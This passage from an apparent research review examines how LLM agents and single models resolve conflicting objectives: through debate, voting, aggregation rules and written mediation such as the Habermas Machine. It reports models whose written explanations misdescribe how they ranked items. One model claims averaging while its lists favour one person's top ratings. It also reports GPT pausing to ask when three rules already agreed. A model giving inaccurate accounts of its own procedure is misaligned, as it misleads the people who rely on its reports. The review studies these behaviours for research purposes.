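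The tone greatly affected how much the agents said they agreed. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies, depending on the group, but in only 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Yet 92 to 97 percent of their answers to the survey questions were the same at the end of the debate as at the start.

Agents that begin with the same answer have little reason to switch, which explains part of this stability. Qian therefore ran another test, secretly instructing one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent changed its answer in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in the ordinary debates. Stating an answer also seems to make agents more likely to keep it. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B would choose its original option rose from 46 percent before it answered to 93 percent afterwards.

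Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap between their results. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which copies of one model had already disagreed, so many of the answers were close to guesses, and their prompt asked the agents to reconsider. They also found that the rate at which agents changed their answers without peers ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

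Qian's result is partly reassuring for an objective that only one agent promotes, because that agent may well hold its position through a debate. It also shows that agents can write that they strongly agree while their answers remain different, so a system that detects agreement from their messages could stop the debate too early.

### Counting the answers that remain

If the agents still disagree after the debate, the result depends on the decision rule. On factual questions, that rule may matter more than the discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested seven benchmarks and found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate. In their mathematical model, an agent is as likely to move away from the right answer as toward it, so debate by itself does not raise expected accuracy.

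The results from Hao and colleagues support the same conclusion. Majority voting was right on 76.2 percent of the 4,900 questions before any revision. It was right on 77.4 percent after the agents reconsidered alone, and on the same share after they read one another's reasoning, which used 57 percent more text than reconsidering alone. Each method was right on 107 questions that the other got wrong.

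In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Under the voting rules, the agents discuss the question and then vote. Under the consensus rules, they continue until enough of them support one answer, which can mean a majority or all of them. Voting did 13.2 percent better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did 2.8 percent better on knowledge tasks. Approval voting, where an agent can support several answers, often ended without a decision.

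Those figures measure accuracy, so they are of limited use to the designer of a system with conflicting objectives. Most debate experiments use questions with a correct answer, so a group that discards a lone agent's correct answer has made an error that can be counted. But when a sustainability agent loses a vote about Paris, there may be no error, because the agents may agree on how crowded Paris is and disagree about how much weight sustainability should have. A rule that produces more correct answers in these experiments could still ignore the same objective every time.

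Even when the rules are equally accurate, they differ in how well they protect a lone agent. Among three agents, a two-thirds requirement protects a lone agent no better than a majority vote. Unanimity gives it a veto, but the veto has no effect if the agent switches its answer as soon as it sees that the others disagree.

### Deciding when to overturn a majority

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, propose a way to recover correct answers that the majority would outvote. They had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions with known answers. After two rounds of debate, the agents were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 percent. Always siding with the majority gave an accuracy of 74.3 percent across all 1,754 questions. Siding with the lone agent only when it was right would have raised this to 84.3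 percent.

Their remedy is a small statistical classifier that estimates, from 22 features of the debate, whether the lone agent is right. Some features describe behaviour, such as whether the lone agent kept its position in every round, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often the majority's members endorsed one another. If the estimated probability exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the majority's answer with the lone agent's.

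When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 percent of the time. Even if all the other reversals replaced correct answers, every 100 reversals would add about 62 correct answers overall. Using a language model to read the debates and judge them gave worse results than keeping the majority's answers. Such a judge may share the blind spots of the models it is judging, according to He and colleagues.

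Eight of the classifier's 22 features are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, so the classifier is not fully independent of language models. For each of the six datasets, the experimenters also chose the threshold that gave the largest net gain on that dataset's predictions. This makes a positive result on those questions likely, and the gain on new questions could be smaller.

The method would be harder still to use for conflicting objectives, because the classifier learns from examples labelled to show when the minority was right. For a travel list, someone would have to label the cases in which the sustainability agent should have prevailed, which is the value judgement the designer hoped to settle. The classifier's features might also be misleading. New arguments are a reasonable sign that a lone agent has noticed something about a factual question. But an agent that objects to ten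 crowded cities for the same reason offers no new argument after the first, even though its later objections are just as sound.

### When the agents need not agree

Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, question whether agents should have to agree. In their main experiment, LLM agents control drones that respond to disasters on a ten-by-ten grid. The severity of each disaster changes over time, and reports can contradict each other. Some groups of drones have different priorities, with one focused on casualties and another on transport costs, for example. The agents discuss the situation in every round. Under "explicit consensus" they then vote on a single plan that all follow, while under "implicit consensus" each decides for itself where to go.

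| Condition | Share of disasters covered |
|---|---|
| Discussion, then separate decisions | 0.952 |
| Separate decisions without discussion | 0.843 |
| Random choices | 0.754 |
| Discussion, then one shared plan | 0.679 |

The shared plan did worse than choosing at random. This suggests that much of its disadvantage came from drones all going to one place and leaving the others uncovered. The top two rows show the effect of discussion more clearly, since coverage rose by 0.109 when the drones talked before deciding separately.

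Wu and Ito also measured how far the drones' actions were from the group's average action. Coverage was highest at a moderate distance, and lower both when all the drones did the same thing and when they hardly ever agreed. Different priorities also seemed to help, since coverage was 0.918 in groups with identical prompts and 0.969 in groups with conflicting roles. These results are exploratory, with only five runs per setting.

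A travel recommender cannot simply copy this design, because the traveller receives one list. Recommending a single city is like the shared plan, in that somebody's choice has to be left out. With a list of ten cities, different agents can fill different places without agreeing on any one city.

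## When one model is asked to combine conflicting preferences

A designer can skip the bargaining and the debate by putting everyone's preferences into one prompt and asking a single model for a recommendation. Technology companies have offered this to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested using the feature for decisions such as "finding a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes". According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join group chats from July 9, 2026. Microsoft (2025) announced a similar feature called Copilot Groups, where up to 32 people share a conversation and the assistant proposes options and tallies votes.

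When a model tallies votes, it follows a rule that everyone in the group knows. Recommending a restaurant to people who disagree is harder, because the answer depends on whether one person's strong dislike outweighs three people's mild enthusiasm. If nobody has specified a rule, the model's recommendation still settles that question, and the group may not notice.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes the task as choosing the action a with the highest value of

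w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves user i and wᵢ is the weight that user receives. The weights have to come from outside the formula. Without an explicit rule for conflicts, the paper suggests, a model may favour assertive wording or whichever role appears most often. Its experiments don't test this, because they give the model a policy to follow, such as putting a chief executive's instruction above an engineer's. Even with a policy, leading models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted.

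### Which rule the lists resemble

One way to find out how a model combines preferences is to give it only numbers and compare its answer with the answers that known rules produce. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, did this with 1,500 invented groups of four people. Each person had random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 numbered, unnamed items. Four small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, were asked to recommend ten items to each group and explain how they chose them. The prompt did not mention any rule.

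The comparison covered the additive rule, least misery, approval voting and "most pleasure", which ranks items by their highest single rating. In the earlier four-city example, most pleasure would tie Paris with Sibiu, since one agent gives each of them a 10. The score measures how closely two ranked lists match, with more weight on the top places. Identical lists score 1.

| Model | Additive, 25 items | Most pleasure, 25 | Least misery, 25 | Additive, 75 items | Most pleasure, 75 | Least misery, 75 |
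|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | **0.92** | 0.88 | 0.82 | **0.77** | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | **0.89** | 0.86 | 0.82 | **0.74** | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | **0.95** | 0.77 | **0.72** | **0.72** | 0.58 |
| Phi-4 14B | **0.91** | **0.91** | 0.79 | **0.81** | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Llama, Mistral and Phi came closest to the additive rule overall, and Gemma came closest to the "most pleasure" rule. The margins were often small, and the models' lists matched every rule better than a random list did. This is partly because the rules overlap, since an item that everyone likes does well under all of them.

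Least misery had the lowest score of the four rules for every model, whether there were 25, 50 or 75 items. The overlap between rules doesn't explain this. A rough calculation with 75 items and four random ratings per item shows that an exact additive list would share six or seven of its ten items with the least-misery list, but only about four with the most-pleasure list. A model that added up the ratings should therefore resemble least misery more than most pleasure. All four models resembled most pleasure more, though Llama and Mistral did so by only 0.01 or 0.02 with 75 items. The ranking score is not a count of shared items, so this is only suggestive, but it fits a model that responds more to high ratings than to low ones. That tendency would hurt a person who mainly wants to avoid a bad result.

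Disagreement within a group made little difference to how closely the models matched the rules. Waterschoot and colleagues compared the 242 groups whose members had the most similar ratings with the 236 whose members differed most. The match was slightly better for the similar groups, but only 12 of the 48 differences exceeded 0.05. This is a weak test of what happens to a minority. All the ratings were random, so even the most divided groups had no real factions, such as three people who agreed about nearly everything and a fourth who did not.

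### Arithmetic errors

A model's list may differ from a rule's because the model weighs people differently or because it makes mistakes. In *Pitfalls*, Waterschoot and colleagues measured the mistakes by telling small models which rule to apply. Accuracy averaged 82 percent for most pleasure, 69 percent for approval voting, 62 percent for the additive rule and 58 percent for least misery. Most pleasure only requires finding the highest rating, while least misery requires finding each item's lowest rating and then comparing them, so a model that misses one low rating can pick the wrong item.

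Phi-4 made almost no errors when groups had up to 80 ratings, but was right only 57 percent of the time when they had 100 to 400. The smallest groups in the test without a named rule had 100 ratings (four people and 25 items), so errors probably explain some of the low scores in that test, including some of those for least misery.

Accuracy also depended on how the prompt arranged the ratings. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 was right in 53 percent of cases when the prompt listed everyone's ratings item by item, and in 24 percent when it listed them person by person. A system that pasted one agent's ratings after another's into a prompt would use the worse layout. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy on the large groups from 57 to 85 percent. Ordinary code does this arithmetic reliably. Because these models are old and small, the result is better evidence for checking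 a model's arithmetic than for any particular error rate today.

### Explanations that do not fit the procedure

A group could try to learn which rule the model used by reading its explanation. Waterschoot and colleagues sorted the explanations by matching key phrases. Averaging the ratings was the most common procedure and appeared in at least 94 percent of Phi's explanations. Since all four people had rated every item, averaging and adding rank the items in the same order, so these explanations roughly fit the additive lists.

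Other explanations were vaguer or harder to believe. With 25 items, 76 percent of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it, for example by calling the items "well-liked by the group". With 75 items, only 23 percent did so, but the share mentioning similarity between users or items rose from 26 to 75 percent. Mistral's explanations cited diversity in 11 percent of cases with 25 items and 64 percent with 75. The items were only numbers with ratings, so the model had no genres, cuisines or locations to diversify.

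Gemma shows the clearest mismatch between explanations and lists. With 25 items, 74 percent of its explanations described averaging, yet its lists were closer to the most-pleasure rule (0.95) than to the additive rule (0.91). People poorly served by a Gemma list would often have read that the model averaged everyone's ratings, when the list leaned toward items that one person loved.

Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have been combining several criteria, which would explain why longer lists of items led to less additive results. Arithmetic errors would produce the same decline, and a model can write the word "diversity" without having used it as a criterion. If the explanations are accurate, then for the same model and number of items, lists whose explanations mention diversity should differ more from the additive list than lists whose explanations don't. Arithmetic errors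 alone would not produce that difference.

In either case, a designer who wants to know how a model treats a minority should compare its recommendations with the ratings. The model's explanation is a separate output and may be wrong.

### Who may choose the rule

Du begins by observing that a model may be able to perfectly apply a rule for combining users' preferences without having any right to choose that rule. This right is called *aggregation-rule authority*. A couple asking for a restaurant recommendation, for instance, might want to keep it for themselves.

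The experiments used 2,000 sets of ratings, each with two users and five options. Half the sets contained random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The other half came from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and each paired two users who had rated the same five films. The additive rule and least misery picked different options in 1,200 sets and the same option in the other 800, which served as controls.

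Du gave each set to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus with three different prompts, which produced 18,000 responses. The first prompt asked for a joint recommendation and did not say who should choose the rule. In the second, the user kept that choice and told the model to ask before recommending anything if different reasonable approaches led to different options. In the third, the user let the model pick a reasonable approach and asked it to explain briefly.

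| Model | Recommended one option, choice of rule left open | User kept the choice | User delegated the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

These figures cover the 1,200 sets on which the two rules disagreed. The last two columns mostly show that the models followed instructions, since the prompts told them when to ask and when to choose. The first column is more informative about ordinary use, because few people who ask for a restaurant will think to mention aggregation rules. When the prompt didn't mention them, the models nearly always chose for the user.

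When users kept the choice, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to pick one. If both users had the same favourite, there was nothing to ask, and GPT recommended that option every time, Claude 98.5 percent of the time and Qwen 82.8 percent.

The models differed more when the users had different favourites but the additive rule and least misery still agreed. Claude went ahead in 65.3 percent of these cases, Qwen in 20.3 percent and GPT in 1 percent. GPT's caution looks excessive, because with two users, an option that has both the highest sum and the highest minimum must also have the highest Nash product, so three well-known rules agree on it. But the caution has some justification, because a fourth rule, most pleasure, may pick a different option. If two people rate one restaurant 6 and 6 and another 10 and 0, only most pleasure picks the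 second.

### One set of ratings, two defensible answers

In Du's sample case, the person writing to the model is one of the two users. The last column below adds the larger of the two users' shortfalls from their own best option, a measure from the earlier fairness tests.

| Option | User's rating | Other person's rating | Sum | Lowest rating | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
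| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 9 | **10** | 1 | **3** |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The additive rule picks C, with a sum of 10 against 8 for D. Least misery picks D, because D's lowest rating is 4 and C's is 1. Moving from C to D gives the user 3 more points and the other person 5 fewer.

People who agree that the worse-off person deserves protection may still disagree about who that is. Option C scores 1 for the user and 9 for the other person, while option D scores 4 for each. D has the higher minimum score and the higher Nash product, which multiplies the two scores (16 against 9). But the user rates nothing above 4. Measured from the best result each person could have had, C leaves the user 3 points short and the other person 0, while D leaves the user 0 short and the other person 5. A designer who minimised the largest shortfall would therefore choose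 C.

Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 makes D the additive winner here, with 1.29 against 1.25 for C. The same rescaling changed no winner in the four-city example.

When the choice of rule was left open, GPT recommended C. When the user kept the choice, GPT explained that the two rules led to C and D and asked which one to use. When the user delegated the choice, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. Each model's stated reason fitted its recommendation, unlike many of the smaller models' explanations. But the user's result (a rating of 1 or 4) depended on which company's model answered.

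Asking which rule to use is more respectful than choosing one silently, but it can favor the person who wrote the prompt, because that person gets to answer. They rated C at 1 and D at 4, so they can gain by choosing the least-misery rule. Letting them pick the rule after seeing the results is close to letting them pick the option. The two users could avoid this by agreeing on a rule before they see the ratings.

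A system of agents with different objectives has a similar problem. If a model asks a traveller how much sustainability should count, it is asking someone whose wishes the personalisation agent already represents, while the residents of a crowded city have no part in the conversation. Even a well-timed question doesn't settle whether the traveller, the platform or a public body should have authority over the rule.

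### How much the models' choices varied

On the sets where the two rules disagreed, nearly every recommendation matched one or the other. The table gives the percentage that matched the additive rule.

| Model | Random ratings, choice left open | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, choice left open | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
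| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

The differences are not due to ability. When Du told the models which rule to apply on 250 of the random sets, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. But these sets had only ten ratings each, while the test of small models without a named rule used at least 100, so the models may be less accurate with a large catalogue.

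The same model can also combine preferences differently depending on the ratings and the prompt. GPT looks almost purely additive on the random ratings and close to evenly divided on the film ratings. Delegating the choice made GPT less additive on the random ratings and the other two models more additive. The prompt that delegated the choice also asked for an explanation, which may have caused part of the change.

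Repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20.4 percent for Claude. Describing the options as restaurants raised the rate to 15.2 percent for GPT and 17.6 percent for Qwen and left Claude's almost unchanged at 20 percent, so two people could get a different restaurant by asking again.

If Claude and Qwen had picked a rule at random each time, in the proportions shown for random ratings, they would have changed their answers in about half of the repeats. They changed far fewer, which suggests that something in the ratings, or in the way the prompt presents them, influences their choices. GPT changed its answer in 8 percent of repeats, close to the 9 percent expected by chance, so its rare departures from the additive rule may be mostly noise.

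The models may accept a slightly lower sum of ratings to spare someone a very bad result, but refuse when the loss is large. Film ratings run only from half a star to five stars, so the differences between sums are usually small, which might explain why GPT chose the option with the higher minimum more often for films. Sorting the existing responses by how much the least-misery option lowers the sum would test this.

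Du therefore treats the percentages as descriptions of behaviour under particular prompts, not as fixed policies. The experiments also cover only two users, five options, preferences stated as numbers and a single turn. The limit to two users matters most for an agent whose objective no other agent shares, because neither of two users can be outvoted. Among three agents, two may have nearly the same preferences, and the experiments cannot show whether a model would notice this or count the shared preference twice. If agents described their objectives in sentences, the model would also have to guess how strongly each one objects before it could apply any rule.

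The form of the question can also matter. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to divide goods among people who valued them differently. When the models had to work out the fairest division themselves, they rarely produced the most equal one unless it also had another attractive property. When given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude consistently favoured equality. When they were not told to be fair, the models maximised total value.

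An example from Hosseini and Khanna shows why telling a model to "be fair" is not enough. Two people divide three goods, which the first person values at 45, 20 and 35 and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest sum |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Highest minimum |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | Exactly equal |

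Dividing equally means discarding the second good, and both people would prefer the division that makes the worse-off person as well off as possible (least misery). A model that uses equality as its standard of fairness can therefore leave everyone worse off than one that uses least misery.

### Choosing a rule to suit the group

A designer can let a model select from a list of rules, rather than fixing one in advance, and leave the calculation to code. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) built such a system for groups choosing a restaurant. Code first works out a recommendation under each of six rules: the additive rule, least misery, most pleasure, approval voting, a majority rule and turn-taking, where members pick restaurants one after another. A language model then predicts how people would rate each recommendation for fairness, satisfaction and likely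 agreement. It makes five predictions per recommendation, and the system uses the rule with the highest average predicted rating.

The predictions come from a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that Waterschoot and colleagues trained on an earlier survey, in which 288 people gave 1,152 assessments of recommendations for invented groups. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote reasons to go with the human scores. Training brought the spread of predicted scores closer to that of the human scores. The system also needs the model to predict the score of a particular recommendation, and a closer spread doesn't show that it can.

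In the final test, 284 new participants rated recommendations to groups of five on a scale from −3 to 3. Each participant saw the results of only one method.

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule selected by the model | **0.82** | 0.68 | **0.81** |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | **0.70** | 0.74 |
| Additive rule | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
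| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority rule | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's selections had the highest average ratings for fairness and agreement and came just behind turn-taking for satisfaction. These differences were small compared with the spread of individual scores, which had a standard deviation of about 1.7 for fairness. The choice of method had no statistically significant overall effect on fairness. But when a group was split into two factions, participants rated the model's selections as significantly fairer than those of the additive rule or approval voting.

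The test included only 16 groups, four of which had a single member whose tastes differed from everyone else's. For those four, the system used the additive rule twice and turn-taking twice, and never least misery. Under the additive rule, four members can easily outvote the fifth. Turn-taking guarantees that person a pick, but the participants judged only the fourth restaurant on the list, which might have been someone else's pick.

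This design is easier to audit than a free-form recommendation, because the system can record which rule it used and anyone can repeat the calculation. It also makes the choice of rule depend on the judgements of survey participants who were not in the groups and had nothing to lose. They were asked whether a recommendation was "fair to all group members", and an outsider may think it is even when the one member who dislikes the restaurant disagrees. A study with real groups that reported the lone member's rating separately from the average would show how often this happens.

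## A mediator's written compromise compared with a numerical rule

A mediator that works in words can write a new option, such as visiting Paris in February when a traveller's agents disagree about crowds, whereas an aggregation rule can choose only among the options it receives. The parties that bargained over the Aberdeen sports complex without a mediator also had to choose from a fixed list of options. But a written compromise is harder to check than a score, so it may sound fair to everyone while giving one side very little.

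### Mediation and aggregation in education

Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Natural-Language Mediation versus Numerical Aggregation in Multi-Stakeholder AI Governance* (2026), with education as their example. Their earlier paper, *Multi-Stakeholder Alignment in LLM-Powered Collaborative AI Systems* (2025), describes a system they designed for tutoring software, in which agents represent students, parents, teachers and institutions. Each agent checks the tutoring program's actions against its own group's policies and gives advice, but the program keeps control of the teaching.

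The 2026 comparison uses stakeholder archetypes, invented representatives of stakeholder groups. The team generated them from persona descriptions and gave them preferences on a five-point scale. In one method, a language model mediated between the archetypes in words. In the other, a single numerical rule combined their scores. Forster and colleagues report that mediation can favour marginalised groups, while numerical aggregation tends to favour total utility, the sum of everyone's satisfaction.

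Forster and colleagues object that one numerical rule cannot represent all numerical rules. An invented example on the same five-point scale shows why. A school is choosing a schedule for online tutoring, and one of the four groups is students who work in the evenings.

| Option | School | Teachers | Parents | Working students | Sum | Lowest rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live session every evening | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | **15** | 1 | 100 |
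| Two live sessions a week | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 | **3** | **144** |
| Optional sessions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 60 |

A mediator that recommended two sessions a week would appear to serve the working students better than the additive rule, which picks a session every evening. The mediator would show no such advantage over least misery or the Nash product, because both rules also pick two sessions a week. The additive rule favours total utility by construction, so the mediator's advantage over it would reflect the choice of rule more than a general weakness of numerical rules.

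The finding about the mediator needs a further test. A language model may protect a group because its scores are low, or because the persona description makes it sound disadvantaged. Swapping the descriptions while keeping the scores would distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for agents with assigned objectives, because an outnumbered agent may not have a sympathetic objective. For example, an agent that represents a booking platform's commissions could be outnumbered three to one and get no help from a mediator that protects groups because they sound disadvantaged.

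### Conditions, exceptions and new options

Suppose the mediator in the tutoring example writes a fourth option, a live session every evening with a recording that employed students may watch by Sunday. If the groups rate it 5, 4, 4 and 4, it has the highest sum (17), the highest minimum (4) and the highest product (320). All three rules would select it, but only after the mediator had written it, because the rules can't generate new options.

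A mediator can help by writing a better option or by choosing differently among the original options than a numerical rule would. An experiment should measure these two effects separately. One way is to restrict the mediator to the original options in some trials and, in others, let the numerical rule choose from a list that includes the mediator's proposals.

Human mediators have used conditions this way. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt wanted the whole Sinai peninsula back, and Israel, which had held it since 1967, wanted Egyptian forces kept away from its border. No line across the peninsula would have satisfied both. The settlement that US President Jimmy Carter mediated returned all of Sinai to Egypt and limited the forces Egypt could station there.

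A score leaves out the reasons behind a preference, which a mediator needs to write a compromise. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, argues that majority voting and averaging often ignore why people disagree. A parent who rates evening sessions 2 out of 5 might object to every evening or only to Thursdays, and making an exception for Thursdays would solve only the second problem.

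Taking the midpoint can also fail when agents have assigned objectives. *QUARE* (2026) describes LLM agents that negotiate software requirements, each on behalf of a quality such as safety or efficiency. In a self-driving example, the safety agent allowed up to 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, so that two channels could verify the result, while the efficiency agent allowed only 30. The midpoint, 265 milliseconds, exceeds the efficiency agent's limit and may still be too short for the verification. A written compromise could instead require a first result within 30 milliseconds, with a full check running alongside it. Engineers would still have to determine whether a car can safely act on the first result.

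### Wording that each side reads its own way

In November 1967, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean it could keep some of the territory, while Arab governments took it to mean Israel had to withdraw from all of it. The wording secured the unanimous vote but did not resolve the main disagreement.

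A mediator between travel agents could write that "the list will favour quieter cities where this suits the traveller". The sustainability agent can read this as a default in favour of quiet cities, and the personalisation agent as permission to ignore them, so both can accept the sentence without agreeing on which cities to list. The program or person that turns it into a list of ten cities then decides whose preference prevails. A designer could check for this kind of disagreement by asking each agent separately what the sentence implies in particular cases, such as whether it allows Paris in August.

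A written compromise also gives each side an unstated weight. As Du showed with restaurant-style choices, models settle on a way of combining ratings that nobody specified. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the implicit weights were unstable in language models that judge one output on behalf of several stakeholders. The resulting changes in score could be large when some stakeholders were much more satisfied than others, and they grew with the number of stakeholders.

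Arithmetic explains the first pattern. If three stakeholders rate an output 9, 9 and 1, moving a tenth of the total weight from one of the 9s to the 1 lowers the weighted score by 0.8. If all three rate it 6, the weights make no difference. A judge is therefore least reliable when one party has lost badly. Zheng and colleagues fix the weights from the request before scoring any candidate, and use separate estimates of how well each candidate serves each role. Their method is again a numerical rule, but a language model supplies the numbers.

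### The Habermas Machine

The best-known evidence on machine-written compromises is about people's political opinions, not objectives that a designer assigned to agents. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) later explained and defended its design.

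Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model, called a personalised reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings. The participants rank the statements the system returns and write critiques of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements. They rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

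The machine therefore contains a numerical rule. Tessler and colleagues report that when its developers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election was most responsible for statements that groups endorsed highly, more so than fluent drafting alone.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all UK residents, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 percent of comparisons. *Agora* (2026) lists clarity, informativeness and perceived impartiality among the qualities on which the machine's statements did well, but a person can find a statement clear and impartial even if it gives them little of what they wanted. Groups were less divided after the process, and a demographically representative UK sample showed a similar convergence on certain topics.

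### How much weight the minority had

Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that the revised statements gave the minority more than proportional weight.

The voting rule probably doesn't explain the minority's influence. The Schulze method always selects a statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Suppose three members of a group rank statements A, B and C in that order, and two rank them C, B, A. Statement A beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins, although two people put it last and nobody put B last. A majority that shares a favourite always gets it. The minority's influence must therefore come from the content of the drafts, from the critiques, or from disagreement within the majority. Such disagreement is common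 among people but less likely between two LLM agents with overlapping objectives.

The original experiment measured each side's influence indirectly, using a regression to estimate how much weight its opinions had in the winning statement. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes the effect more modestly, as ensuring that the statements mentioned dissenting voices. A statement could mention an objection at length and still recommend what the majority wanted.

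*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticises the result for holding only on average and calls for guarantees that apply in every deliberation. If a minority of 20 percent has a weight of 25 percent in nine deliberations and none in the tenth, its average weight is 22.5 percent, which exceeds its share even though the minority in the tenth deliberation has no influence. The paper also asks whether the drafts cover a wide enough range, since the election can only choose among statements the model wrote.

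Tessler and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in their 2025 paper. They call the voting rule a "transparent lever" because a designer who wants to amplify minority voices can replace it without changing the rest of the machine. An earlier version combined predicted ratings, under rules that ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissenting participant. They caution that ratings may not be comparable between people and may reward exaggeration.

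Changing the rule doesn't help if the predicted rankings are wrong. Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may misread people who struggle to articulate their views or who write in non-standard English, so the result would favour the more articulate. They suggest accounting for each prediction's uncertainty, but acknowledge this would not fully remove the bias.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) warns that mediation left entirely to language models may optimise too hard for agreement and collapse the range of views. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does nothing to inform participants, so any common ground it finds depends on what they already know. A mediator also can't represent people who refuse to take part, however fair its voting rule. A separate study cited in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found that participants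 were less willing to join deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

*Habermolt* (2026) is closer to a system of agents because AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time to keep reading and replying. Each representative still acts for a person who can complain if it gets their view wrong. An agent assigned a goal such as sustainability represents no such person, so a mediator's misreading of that goal is harder to notice.

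### Summaries that lose minority positions

Ordinary language models, without the Habermas Machine's training and simulated election, seem to treat minorities less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues studied summaries of large public consultations. They collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, and 4,500 people judged how representative, informative and neutral the summaries were, and whether they would approve them for policy use.

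Language models were poor substitutes for these human judges, so Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model on the human judgements to rate summaries from individual perspectives. They used it to evaluate 18 language models and found persistent weaknesses. The main one was that summaries underrepresented minority positions. Summaries also changed with the order in which the model received the opinions.

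This doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's results. A model condensing thousands of comments has to leave most of them out, whereas a small group's opinions can all fit into one statement. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could also object before the final version.

Zhu and colleagues, too, studied human opinions rather than assigned objectives, and a mediator between three agents has far less to condense. The order effect is the easier one to check in such a system. If the mediator always reads the popularity agent's case first and the sustainability agent's last, the designer can shuffle the order, rerun the mediator and see whether the compromise changes.

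### Compromises as points in a space of texts

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) treats the search for a compromise as a geometry problem. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Each simulated agent has an ideal sentence and prefers sentences closer to it. In the simplest version, an agent accepts a proposal if it is closer to the agent's ideal than the status quo is.

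Each agent starts as a coalition of one. The mediator picks two coalitions and suggests a text between theirs, nearer to the larger coalition's. The members who accept it form a new coalition, and the process stops when one coalition contains a majority of the agents. To write a suggestion, GPT-3.5 drafts ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts, and the program selects the one closest to the average of the two original texts, weighted by coalition size. For example, if a coalition of four agents and a lone agent are 10 units apart, the weighted average is 2 units from the coalition and 8 from the lone agent.

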